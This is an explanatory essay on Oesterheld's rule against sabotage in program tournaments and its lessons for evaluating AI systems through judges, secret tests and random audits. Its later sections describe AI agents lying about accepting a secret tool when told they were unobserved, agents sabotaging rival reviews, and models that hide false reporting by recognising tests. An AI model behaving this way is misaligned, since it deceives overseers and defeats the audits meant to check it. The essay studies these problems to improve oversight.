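In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposes a rule against sabotage in tournaments where people submit programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players can each gain from cooperation but are tempted to betray each other. Usually, every program plays every other, and the organizer ranks them by total points. A program can then improve its rank by hurting an opponent, even if it loses some points itself.

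Suppose program P is on course to score 500 points and program R 510. When they meet, P can give up one point to reduce R's score by 100. P does so and finishes ahead, 499 to 410.

Oesterheld's solution is to divide the programs at random into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organizer ranks it only within its own. If P and R are in different groups, P loses a point by attacking R and gains nothing, because its rivals are the other programs in its own group, which it never plays.

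Fang and colleagues' study of Chinese cities offers some indirect support, since rivalry between mayors reduced business between cities in the same province but had no clear effect on business across provincial borders. Like programs in different groups, mayors in different provinces can deal with each other without affecting their own rank.

Splitting the programs into two groups makes each program's average result less precise. With 40 programs, each one faces 39 opponents in the usual format, but only 20 if it plays just the other group. If a program's result varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its average rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The organizer would need 78 programs to get back to 39 opponents each. Playing more rounds against the same opponents reduces the effect of luck within each match but does not show how a program copes with different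 opponents. The organizer also can't draw new groups several times and average the ranks, because a program's opponents in one draw would then be its rivals in the final ranking.

The rule is most useful in small tournaments, where the incentive for sabotage is strongest, but losing half the opponents also does the most harm there. In a contest between two players, one player's loss is always the other's gain, whereas in a large field a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so hurting it brings little benefit.

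Outsiders can also undo the rule's effect. If the organizer publishes the programs, anyone can run the usual tournament and announce a single winner. Even if the organizer publishes only the scores, people may treat the highest score in either group as the real winner. Entrants who care about that unofficial title then have a reason to sabotage again. Publishing each score relative to the group's best would hide how the groups compare, unless both contain nearly identical programs, whose scores would reveal how the two scales relate. Publishing only ranks would hide more, but readers couldn't see whether first and second place were almost tied.

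The two groups leave some problems unsolved. An entrant who cares only about coming first may still prefer a risky program that usually fails to a reliable one that finishes tenth. A developer with a program in each group could also design one to lose to the other.

Conference organizers can apply the same idea to peer review by barring authors from reviewing papers that compete with their own. This removes the direct gain from giving a rival a low score, but it doesn't stop reviewers from helping allies, which was the more common form of dishonesty in Li and colleagues' simulated conferences.

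### What has been tried with AI

Oesterheld reports no test of his proposal. Researchers who experiment with competing AI systems have mostly varied the judge, the instructions or the training formula rather than the size and number of prizes.

The clearest success came from changing the training formula. Gao and colleagues' corrected method greatly reduced their model's error. It stops an attempt from benefiting when another attempt's reward falls, much as Oesterheld's two groups would. Developers can make this correction because they write the reward themselves, but nobody can do the same for the prestige of leading a public ranking.

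Changing the judge has had mixed results. The neutral judge in Ma and colleagues' debates reduced competitive behaviour but made the agents worse at difficult searches. Judges that could compare an answer with a reliable reference seem harder to exploit. Automatic air monitors have a similar effect, because in both cases the evaluator no longer depends only on what the contestant presents.

An evaluator can also keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. This reduces the effort developers divert to the test, but it does not stop them from entering many variants and publishing the best score. Arena's "preliminary" label only partly addresses that practice. Developers also learn a little about the hidden questions from each score the evaluator returns, so a secret test gradually becomes less useful unless someone replaces the questions.

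### Random audits

The advantage of random audits is that contestants do not know which work the evaluator will check. China's mayors could predict which years the national birth surveys would take place and prepare for them. They could not get by with behaving well only in audit years if an audit might come at any time.

Fear may make even rare audits effective against officials, but if training simply copies the winning answers, a model learns from audits only when they change which answer wins. Suppose that a fabricated answer beats an honest one 60% of the time, and that an audit disqualifies it whenever it detects the fabrication. The fabricated answer then wins in

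60% × (1 − chance of detection)

of these contests. Honest answers gain ground only if this falls below 50%, which requires the audits to catch more than one fabrication in six. If fabricated answers would otherwise win 90% of the time, the audits must catch at least 44% of them.

AI agents may also respond to the threat of an audit within a session, but a weak threat might have little effect. In Li and colleagues' simulated conferences, where sabotage was common among allies, a dishonest review carried a 1% chance of a two-round suspension, an expected penalty of only a fiftieth of a round.

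Some of the behaviour in Zeng and Rudzicz's 2026 experiments depended on whether the agents expected to be checked. When the researchers asked agents whether they had accepted a secret tool, nearly all the false denials came from agents that had been told the observer could not see the record. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the secret channel 62% of the time when the offer included ethical concerns, but 33% when it also included a warning of penalties.

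These agents learned about the checks from their instructions. The problem is harder if a model can work out for itself that it is being tested, for example because the task looks artificial. Auditing at random times does not help if the content of the audit reveals that it is a test. Suppose that model B makes false reports in real use but never when it recognizes a test, while model A never recognizes tests.

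| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in real use | 4% | 10% |
| Share of tests the model recognizes | 0% | 80% |
| False reports in tests | 4% | 2% |

An evaluator who ranks the models by test results will choose B, although B makes false reports more than twice as often in real use. Running more tests would only measure the misleading 2% more precisely. If developers repeatedly keep the models with the best test results, they may unintentionally select for the ability to recognize tests. The models then resemble officials who clean the river only upstream of the monitor, except that the evaluator may not know which tests the models have recognized.

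One way around the problem is to audit real work. An operator could save a record of every finished job and check a random sample, so that the model has no artificial task to recognize. If a model makes a false report in one job out of a hundred, a sample of 300 jobs has a 95% chance of containing at least one false report. For a fault that occurs once in a thousand jobs, the operator would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding it. The operator also needs a reliable way to tell whether a report was false. Even then, the model may already have done the damage by the time an audit finds the fault.
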